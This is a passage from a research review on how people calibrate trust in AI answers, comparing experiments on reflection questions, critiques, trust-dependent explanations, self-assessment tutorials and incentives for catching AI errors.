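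They then tested eight real models, scoring the match between predicted human beliefs and actual answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's belief that it would be correct, and α is how much more weight wrong answers carry than right ones. The researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers carried 99 times the weight, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

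The ranking is uncertain. Because the score puts so much weight on errors, it is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong. That was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, and a 1-point gap from 500 sampled pairs of questions may well be chance. The level of doubt matters more than the ranking. For every model, people would have put the chance of a correct answer at around 60% on the questions it got wrong.

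More experience with an AI doesn't reliably correct people's expectations about its abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 experiment, found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which participants were fairly good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model.

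An AI doesn't have to resemble a person to be predictable, though. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet nobody misjudges them. Predictability depends on whether users can learn the AI's limits. A lesson can teach those limits if someone has mapped them, but users who reflect on a few remembered answers are likely to assume the limits are where a human's would be.

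### Beliefs about older models

Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. Estonian students in Puppart and Aru's experiment read a text that correctly warned that ChatGPT could get mathematics wrong. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best models now outperform human baselines on competition-level mathematics, and that scores on a well-known coding benchmark have risen from 60% to nearly 100%. It also reports that models still fail to read analogue clocks, though this may soon change too.

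*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls this mistake underclaiming, in which people focus on the limits of current systems and overlook gradual improvement. Its example is a 2018 claim that machines had matched human translators. The claim rested on a flawed test, but by 2025 it looked much more reasonable, so someone who remembered only the debunking would now be wrong.

First impressions may make such beliefs last longer. A literature review in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people who see a system's weaknesses early later underestimate it, and that they tend to decide once and for all whether a language model can or can't do something. Even without this bias, correction is slow. Suppose a user learned from ten answers that her chatbot is right half the time, and a new version is right 95% of the time. If she treats it as the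 same chatbot and follows the formula above, she will need to check about 80 answers before her estimate of its accuracy reaches 90%. She could get there much faster by disregarding the old record, but to do that she has to know that the model has changed.

Specialists have trouble keeping up too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes understanding of AI capabilities as fragmented and often outdated. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers predicted the abilities of new models from the abilities of models from the previous six months. The method badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models that appeared in early 2025, which differed from earlier models.

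Searches up to December 2026 found no study that compared the public's estimates of current models with their measured abilities across a range of tasks, so it's unclear whether most people now underestimate AI. The nearest evidence comes from single experiments. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants' estimates of an AI's accuracy missed the true rate by 18.4 percentage points on average, or by 13.8 points among those given extra information. The two groups' average estimates were almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so averages can hide large individual errors. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Someone could easily underestimate a chatbot's mathematical ability while overestimating how much time it saves them.

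This weakens the case for asking people what an AI is generally good and bad at. If they base their answers on a chatbot from two years ago, thinking carefully may make them more confident but no less wrong. Questions about a single AI response depend much less on past experience.

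## Which questions help people find errors, and at what cost

A reflection exercise sometimes fails because the researchers asked the wrong question. Suppose a tenant is checking a letter about her rent. "Which clause supports this?" directs her to her lease, whereas "What would happen if this were wrong?" gives her a reason to check but doesn't tell her where to look. If she is in a hurry, she may worry briefly about the rent and send the letter anyway.

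Supporters can also use this reply to excuse any failure by blaming the question's wording. To back it up, they need experiments showing that one question helps people find more errors than another, and that the best question helps more than no question. Several of the experiments below instead record only how much people thought, or how much they believed they had thought.

### Making people think first

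Cognitive forcing began in fields such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Each interrupts a quick, habitual judgement when a person would otherwise act on it.

The most cited experiment is *To Trust or to Think*, which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published in 2021. Their forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

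Later papers disagree about what participants in the 2021 experiment had to do. Ghosh and colleagues write that they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) groups the experiment with designs that change when or how people see the advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first. The difference matters because someone who has already committed to an answer may resist the AI to defend it, without having looked for any fault in the advice. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that an interruption can reduce over-reliance, but weak evidence that any particular question does.

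The benefit also varied between people and was largest for those who enjoy effortful thinking, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026). De Jong and colleagues found the same in a 2025 experiment that showed people only part of the AI's explanation. Participants worked with the partial explanation when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Forced thinking may therefore help least on the problems where people most need help.

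Wording does seem to affect how well people detect faults in logic. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI phrased its explanations as questions, asking whether a conclusion followed from a reason. People detected logically flawed claims better with these questions than when the AI stated its explanation. This fits *Think Before You Accept*, where students who had to give reasons caught a bad inference much more easily than they caught an invented theory.

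### What does the plan assume?

Ghosh and colleagues compared two questions directly and counted errors. They studied plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now show before or alongside a long piece of work. A user who reads the plan can in principle see that the AI has misunderstood the job, but people can also accept a plan without checking it, as they can with any other AI output.

The 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, each reviewed AI work on five writing tasks. The first, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a rewrite of council minutes and a summary of a news article. GPT-4o had written all the plans and drafts in advance, and everyone saw the same ones. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: a wrong step in the review analysis, a missing step in the minutes,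 and irrelevant steps in the news summary. Each draft followed its plan, so the errors affected the drafts too.

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were for use. They then went through one of four procedures:

- **No question (60 people):** they clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions (45 people):** they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either from a list of options or in their own words.
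- **What if (50 people):** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

Afterwards, participants rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. Ghosh and colleagues checked this feedback against the planted errors and counted a missed error as over-reliance, even if the participant expressed vague distrust.

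People who answered the assumptions question missed the fewest errors and people who answered the what-if question missed the most, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but the effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was significant, including the one between people who answered the assumptions question and people who were asked no question.

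There was no sign that the assumptions question just made people suspicious. Suspicious people should have complained more about the sound plans, but the group asked this question had the lowest under-reliance of the four, and the group asked no question had the highest. These differences were not significant and were based on only two plans, one of them for a 45-word notice.

Asking the what-if question in addition to the assumptions question had no measurable benefit. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that doing two exercises in a row may leave people with too little attention for each.

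### A result that appears backwards

Anyone deciding whether to add a question most needs to know how it compares with asking none, and the paper reports two different results. The main analysis finds no significant difference. In an appendix, a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between people finds a significant effect for the assumptions question, which seems to make people less accurate.

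| Adjusted share of accurate feedback | No question | Assumptions | What if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 52% | 33% | 58% | 42% |
| If the outcome was coded backwards | 48% | 67% | 42% | 58% |

The most likely explanation is that the model counted mistakes as successes. The order in the appendix is the exact reverse of the order in the main analysis. People also did worse on the plans with errors in the main analysis, but better on them in the appendix. The appendix also shows people with more open-minded habits of thought doing worse, which would be odd if true.

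If the coding is backwards, the assumptions question led to more accurate feedback than no question. The reported odds ratio relative to the group with no question is 0.45 (p = 0.002), so reversing it makes the odds of accurate feedback about 2.2 times as high with the assumptions question. But the appendix also gives p = 0.33 for what should be the same comparison, while the smaller gap between the assumptions question and both questions together has p = 0.06. That makes little sense with groups of similar size, so some labels are probably mixed up too. Rerunning the model with the outcome checked would settle this. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, while its advantage over no question is likely but unconfirmed.

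### Why one question may have worked better

Ghosh and colleagues think that identifying assumptions suits plans because each step already contains some, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a change and trace its consequences through the rest of the plan. Twelve other people tried both questions in interviews while thinking aloud. After the assumptions question, one went back to a step and realised that the AI was assuming access to information that the source did not contain. Many responded to the what-if question by double-checking the plan's logic, without really imagining an alternative. One said the what-if question was "more mental work than I expected".

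The what-if question may also have directed people to the wrong steps. It had them pick the most critical step, which is often a sensible one. The planted error in the news summary was irrelevant steps, which nobody would pick as most critical. The assumptions question let people examine any step, and on average they examined more than the one required.

The result for the assumptions question may partly support those who think people need facts, rather than supporters of reflection. GPT-4o wrote the answer options for this question separately for each step, including one distractor, while the what-if question used a fixed template. People in the assumptions group therefore received new, specific statements about the plan, some of which may have come close to naming the fault. An experiment could separate the effect of reflection from the effect of this added information by asking people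 for assumptions without offering any options.

### Critiques beside the AI's suggestions

An AI can also supply reasons for doubt. In *It makes you think* (2025), Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues tested "provocations", critiques of one or two sentences that appeared next to an AI's suggestions. The 24 participants, mostly experienced spreadsheet users, shortlisted either charities for a grant or bad films for a family evening. The AI proposed factors for ranking the candidates, such as the size of the grant requested, and half the participants also saw a critique of each factor. One critique was that a larger grant does not necessarily have a greater impact.

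In interviews and while thinking aloud, people who saw the critiques described reconsidering their criteria, noticing gaps in the data and looking up what a measure meant. One concluded that box office takings reflect a film's popularity more than its quality. But the researchers found no significant effect on overall scores for reflection or trust, or on how varied the final shortlists were. With 12 people in each group, they could have missed small or moderate effects.

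Unexpectedly, people who saw the critiques agreed less strongly that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong. Their average was 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people who didn't see critiques (p = 0.039). They may have felt that the critiques made their own doubts unnecessary. The questionnaires contained dozens of items, so one or two surprises could arise by chance, but this result deserves a follow-up because it suggests that critiques could make people question the AI less. Drosos and colleagues measured only what people reported, said and did in the interface. The study can't show whether critiques help people find errors, because a shortlist of films has no right answer.

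### Questions written by an AI

People sometimes cite *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) as evidence that reflective questions fail. The study's 108 participants chose between meals for managing diabetes. They answered each of 20 problems alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing one of six additions to that answer. For 18 participants, the addition was a set of AI-generated questions about the answer. Others saw, for example, a written explanation or the AI's level of confidence.

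Participants did follow bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer in 46% of cases. When it was right, people who had first answered incorrectly corrected themselves in 42%. Participants were therefore about as easy to mislead as to help. But these figures pool all six groups and appear to compare people's first answers with those they gave after seeing only the AI's suggestion, before any questions. They illustrate the problem the questions were meant to solve but don't measure whether the questions solved it.

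Chen and colleagues give conflicting results for the group that was asked questions. They first report that the questions significantly improved reliance, with people following more right advice and less wrong advice, but later describe reliance as worse. The text gives a significant fall in trust for this group, but the results table shows that fall for a group that saw charts of past performance, and a smaller, non-significant fall for the question group. The question group's accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.30). The study recorded whether people chose correctly, but not whether they could identify the AI's mistake. With 18 people and conflicting accounts, the result shouldn't count as evidence for or against the questions.

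One participant complained that the AI kept mentioning pizza on a plate that clearly had none. Another saw a similar mistake and wanted to choose the other plate. A question can help people find errors just by showing how the AI has labeled the food, as long as they can see the plate.

### Questions about a person's own reasons

Tian and colleagues focused their questions on the user rather than the AI. They argue that most reflection tools direct attention to the AI's output, although bad decisions often start with gaps in a person's own reasoning.

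Their task was to predict whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, using eight features such as living area and kitchen quality. Participants first made a prediction, chose the features that supported it and stated their confidence. A model trained on past sales then examined this argument. For each feature the person had left out, it calculated how much its own confidence in the person's prediction would change if the feature were added:

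change = P(prediction | chosen features + new feature) − P(prediction | chosen features)

In the paper's example, someone predicts a high price because the house is large and in good condition. From those two features alone, the model's confidence in that prediction would be 67%. Adding the three bedrooms raises it 11 points to 78%. Because the change is more than 4 points, the person gets a question about how their confidence would change if they took the bedrooms into account. After answering, they see the model's figure and what the sales records suggest. Similar steps cover features that undermine the prediction and the best case for a different price, and the person never sees the model's own prediction.

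The researchers randomly assigned 402 people to four groups. One group worked alone, one saw the model's recommendation with its confidence and an explanation, one saw evidence for and against each price band, and one answered the questions. Everyone judged five houses alone, then ten in their assigned condition, then five alone again. The model was right on 80% of the houses at each stage. The table compares the group that answered the questions with the group that saw recommendations. The d' and c values come from the published averages.

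| | Recommendation | Questions about own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| d' | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| c | −0.64 | −0.34 |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

With the questions, over-reliance fell significantly and under-reliance rose significantly. People's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones hardly changed, so most of the effect seems to be greater caution about following the AI. Per 100 houses, people with the questions matched about two or three fewer of the AI's wrong predictions and about six fewer of its right ones. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people who worked alone.

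The drop in over-reliance may not reflect caution, because people who answered the questions never saw the model's prediction and so could neither accept nor reject it. When their answer matched a wrong prediction, they and the model may simply have made the same mistake. The group that saw evidence for and against each price is a fairer comparison, because it didn't see the prediction either. Tian and colleagues report no significant difference in over-reliance between the two groups, so hiding the prediction may explain much of the drop. They measured final decisions, not whether people found errors in the AI's output or in their own arguments.

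Over-reliance fell clearly only among people who knew something about property, people who were very familiar with AI, and people with a degree. This fits the idea that questions help people use knowledge they already have. But the researchers examined many subgroups, and people rated their own familiarity, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

In a much smaller study, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tried to make writers reflect on how much they borrow from an AI. They built an editor that shows, as a person writes, how closely the text resembles the AI's suggestion. Four students tried it, and their comments suggest only that it made them more aware of reusing the AI's words. In the larger experiment that led to the editor, the researchers had checked the AI's suggestions for accuracy, so there were no planted errors to find.

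### Time, effort and annoyance

A question can improve people's judgement but take too much time to be worth asking. The time needed to avoid one error depends on the extra time per answer (t), the share of answers that are wrong (e), and the drop in the share of wrong answers that people accept (r).

time per error avoided = t / (e × r)

In the writing experiment in *Think Before You Accept*, half the suggestions were flawed. Giving reasons took roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion, and acceptance of the flawed ones fell by 24 percentage points, which is about three minutes for each flawed suggestion avoided. If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time and acceptance fell by the same amount, avoiding each flawed suggestion would take about 31 minutes, which is too long for most everyday uses. Ren's three questions added a similar 18 seconds per task.

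The effort people reported varied more than the time they spent would suggest. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between their four groups, though people rated the assumptions question as less demanding than the two questions together. In the house-price study, however, people who went through the long dialogue reported more effort than any other group, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer would have preferred a plain recommendation. Some found the amount of information confusing, and one participant said it increased their self-doubt. The 22 who preferred the dialogue valued thinking for themselves and keeping control of the decision.

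People's preferences are also a poor guide to which questions catch errors. In the experiment with plans, participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination caught no more errors than the assumptions question. Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the two ratings did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six of the twelve people preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question. A company that chose its prompts by asking users would probably have picked the combination, which takes longer than the assumptions question alone without catching more errors.

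Short questions may be acceptable to most people. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their twelve interviewees what they would want in everyday tools, ten chose one or both of the questions. However, these interviewees were in a paid study with an hour set aside. Participants in the study of provocations said they would be less attentive under time pressure or when little was at stake. One said critiques could put people off if they were doing "a quick and dirty job".

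De Jong sees this as a problem for employers as well as designers. Organisations usually buy AI tools to work faster, and a tool that keeps stopping people works against that aim. Staff with output targets will be tempted to click through the questions. If a competitor sells the same assistant without the questions, buyers may prefer it.

### When the questions become routine

Answering the same question repeatedly may also become routine. De Jong argues that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they learn to dismiss security warnings. A participant in the study of provocations said they were used to "seeing" and "ignoring" warning text. The tenant might think carefully about "Which clause supports this?" in January but answer it automatically by March.

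This is plausible, but the experiments in this section can't test it. Participants saw the assumptions question on five tasks and the questions about house prices on ten houses, all in a single session. De Jong likewise criticizes the field because most studies measure reliance immediately after an intervention. The longer studies de Jong cites, including ones on logistics planners working with an AI system and chess players using AI feedback, examined how trust or skill developed over time. De Jong doesn't describe any of them as testing reflection prompts.

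A few results suggest what a longer study might find. The most encouraging is Salomon's finding, cited by Drosos and colleagues, that asking readers questions at intervals, such as what image they had formed from a text, led to a lasting improvement in comprehension. The French pupils in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* still asked more follow-up questions, unprompted, two days after their workshop. But the participants who answered questions about house prices did not improve significantly more than the other groups once they judged houses alone again. That test measured knowledge of house prices, though, so they might still have become better at questioning an AI.

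De Jong also worries that people may come to depend on the prompts. A doctor who questions an AI's diagnosis only when the software prompts her may not have learned to question it on her own. If the hospital changes its software, she could lose both the AI's familiar advice and her habit of checking it. To test this, researchers would have to remove the prompts after some weeks and see whether people still caught planted errors.

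Varying the questions might slow the decline. De Jong cites Anderson and colleagues (2015), who found that people got used to computer warnings less when the warnings' appearance changed. The assumptions question already varies, because its answer options are new for every step of every plan, while the what-if question is worded the same way each time. If routine is the main danger, the gap between the two questions should grow over weeks of use.

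## Whether a change in trust changes what people do

Much of the research on reflection, especially in classrooms, measures only what people think of an AI afterwards. That is useful only if their opinions affect what they do. If the tenant forms an accurate opinion of her chatbot but still copies "one month" into her letter, reflection hasn't helped her.

### Trust after one problem and reliance on the next

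*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked people's trust in a simulated AI over 30 problems. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, based on everything they had seen so far. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients.

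Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted whether they accepted its advice on the next. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Doctors with higher trust accepted more advice, both right and wrong, which suggests that trust mainly reflects how cautious people are.

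The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. But the researchers grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages. This hides most of the variation between individual decisions, and trust predicts those decisions much less well.

The correlation also doesn't show that trust caused the reliance. Someone who is weak at science has good reason both to trust the AI more and to follow it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closer to a causal test because its experiments randomly assigned people to advisers that were always right or always wrong. With feedback, a bad record lowered both trust and reliance. But the record may have affected reliance directly rather than through people's stated trust.

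An accurate opinion of the AI would also have helped little on the science questions. The better of the two simulated AIs was right 71% of the time, and people working alone were right 67% of the time. By the formula used earlier for the hotel reviews, the AI would be right in about 55% of disagreements, so someone who knew only these two accuracy figures could do no better than follow it every time. Participants got about 62% of these cases right, probably by using the AI's stated confidence and their own knowledge of the question. Knowing an AI's overall accuracy helps much more when the AI is far more or far less accurate than the user.

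### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to correct for trust instead of changing it. When a participant's last rating was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When the rating was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation in advance for every option, right or wrong, so their presence did not indicate whether the AI was correct.

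The researchers measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low cut this total by 9% to 38%, and showing counter-arguments when trust was high cut it by 19% to 36%. The 38% is the largest reduction from several comparisons, and it applies only to low-trust decisions where the participant and the AI disagreed.

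A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group.

| | Ordinary advice | Explanations that depended on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The explanations could themselves change people's later trust, so the high-trust decisions in the two groups may come from different kinds of people. In the experiments with the simulated AI, the gains were usually smaller when the researchers counted all disagreements, regardless of the participant's trust. When they averaged results by participant, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to be included.

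Timing mattered as well as content. Showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate, perhaps because they saw many persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses. A ten-second pause before the final answer, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit of the counter-arguments may come from slowing people down. But a ten-second message that the AI was thinking didn't help people whose trust was low.

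To use this method, an assistant needs an estimate of how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of each session, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings people gave, so in practice the assistant would probably have to ask users how much they trust it.

Asking people to rate their trust in the AI did little by itself to improve how they used its advice. People who gave a rating after each of 30 problems, once they had learned whether the AI was right, accepted 34.8% of wrong advice, compared with 37.2% among people who gave no ratings. They rejected 40.7% of right advice, compared with 42.0%. That puts d' at about 0.6 with the ratings and 0.5 without them. A rating takes a few seconds and requires no thought about the AI's particular strengths or weaknesses, so a fuller exercise could do more.

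### People who distrust an AI and use it anyway

When asked how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, people who had used the always-wrong adviser gave it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. Yet 61% of them had just followed the always-wrong adviser on the last question. They gave their ratings after learning the answer to that question, so some of their distrust may have come too late to affect their choice.

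In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve an expert's view, talked to an AI and then decided again. Of the dimensions of trust in the questionnaire, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and it did so less than half as strongly as the person's initial decision (standardised coefficients of 0.21 and 0.48). The researchers also varied how warm and how personalised the AI was, and found no evidence that these features affected reliance through trust.

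Convenience is one reason people use an AI they doubt. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of bothering them or looking incompetent. They knew that AI makes mistakes, but it was always available and wouldn't judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but said nobody else was there to help at two in the morning.

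Pal and colleagues conclude from eight interviews that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. So few interviews can't establish that, particularly since the researchers didn't observe the students' everyday use of AI. The students also described where they go for help, whereas most experiments measure whether people accept an answer they are given. A student could use a chatbot because it is convenient but accept its answers only when she trusts them. In that case, reflection might help her judge the answers better without making her use the chatbot less.

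Encountering false answers doesn't always lower trust. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% reported that false answers had left their trust unchanged, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Ryser and colleagues emphasise that people mostly changed how they used the AI, for example by checking more when an error would matter. Many of the written answers fit that description, but about half the users had also lost some trust.

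In the survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. They probably overstated how much they checked, since some who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show whether people checked more after encountering false answers.

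The survey also taught participants a little about AI's weaknesses by showing them an example of a false answer. A few lost trust while taking it. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether, but nobody checked whether they did. In the debugging exercise with hotel reviews, by contrast, reliance fell while trust stayed almost level. A trust questionnaire alone could therefore miss a change in behaviour or suggest one that never happened.

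### Confidence in one's own answer

Whether people follow an AI also depends on how much they trust their own judgment. A tenant who doubts a chatbot's summary will probably still follow it if she doubts her own reading of legal language even more. Lowering her trust in the chatbot changes what she does only if she comes to trust it less than her own reading.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their first answer, and 36% of the time when they had the highest. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but the pattern is consistent with the much larger experiments on always-right and always-wrong advisers.

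Being less confident helps only if the person is likely to be wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects self-assessment, cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more sensibly. This suggests a reflection exercise should cover the user's strengths and weaknesses as well as the AI's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested an exercise of this sort. The 249 participants solved two batches of six logic puzzles, answering each puzzle alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice, which was right on four puzzles in each batch. Between the batches, about half the participants took a tutorial in which they solved four more puzzles, saw the correct answers and read an explanation of each mistake they made. The AI was wrong on two of these four puzzles, so the tutorial exposed its errors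 too. The other participants did the same four puzzles without feedback.

After each batch, participants estimated how many of the six puzzles they had got right. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 puzzles to 1.14. Trust in the AI barely changed, from 3.00 out of 5 before the tutorial to 3.02 after (p = 0.95). Overall reliance didn't change significantly either, but the averages combined two opposite trends.

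| | Had underestimated their score (37 people): before → after | Had overestimated their score (50 people): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves and may have harmed those who had underestimated themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI. However, chance could produce similar results. With only six puzzles, some people underestimated their score because they had been lucky, and others overestimated it because they had been unlucky. That luck would not carry over to the next batch, so both groups would move towards the average even without a tutorial. They finished at 55% and 51%, close to the average of 57% for all participants over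 both batches. Chance could also explain the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right.

Ruling this out requires comparing these groups with similar people who did not take the tutorial, but the published before-and-after analysis covers only those who took it. When the researchers compared everyone on the second batch, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance at the strict threshold they had set. It therefore remains unclear whether showing people their own errors improves their use of AI.

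The same study is often cited as evidence that overconfident people rely on AI too little. In the first batch, people who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, while those who judged their score correctly switched in 53%. But ignoring a mostly reliable AI lowers a person's score, which makes an ordinary estimate look too high. Some of these people may have seemed overconfident because they had ignored good advice.

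Using an AI can itself raise a person's confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In their first experiment, 200 people could ask for advice that ChatGPT had written. Those who asked tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

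The extra confidence didn't reflect careful checking. The researchers had deleted an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans. People who chose to take the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed key information, even though they had all read that such systems can make mistakes. Missing steps may be especially hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. If the tenant's summary left out a clause about repainting the flat, for example, she could check every line of the summary against the lease and never notice. It might therefore be better to ask her what a good summary should contain before she reads the chatbot's version and it affects her confidence.

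### "I don't know" and the effect of money

In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

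In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, with advice this bad, participants can't have been delegating sensibly. But participants had no record of the model's errors, so anyone who believed that chatbots are good at film trivia had reason to follow the advice and feel confident. The experiments show how harmful mistaken trust can be, but not that people ignored their own doubts about the AI.

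Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results for the 843 people in the third main experiment, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
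|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for advice (of 6) | – | – | 5.3 | 4.5 |

When people had access to the AI, money made them consult it less and get more answers right. Money also made them decline more often, but still far less often than people without AI. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

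Even with money at stake, people did worse with access to AI. On these averages, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while a person who declined every question would lose nothing.

The payments reduced people's reliance on the AI without giving them any information about it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the payments raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, while their confidence barely changed (75.9 without payments and 73.5 with them). People seem not to have bothered to use their own knowledge until money was at stake. The researchers didn't measure trust or record whether people looked answers up elsewhere, so it is unclear how people improved.

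Incentives affect how far other results apply outside the laboratory. Several experiments on reflection and information, including those by Ghosh and colleagues and by Behzad and colleagues, offered bonuses for good work, so their participants may have checked more carefully than someone asking a chatbot an idle question at home. The tenant should be more careful with a month's rent at stake than she would be for 10 cents, if she thinks of the rent before she sends the letter.
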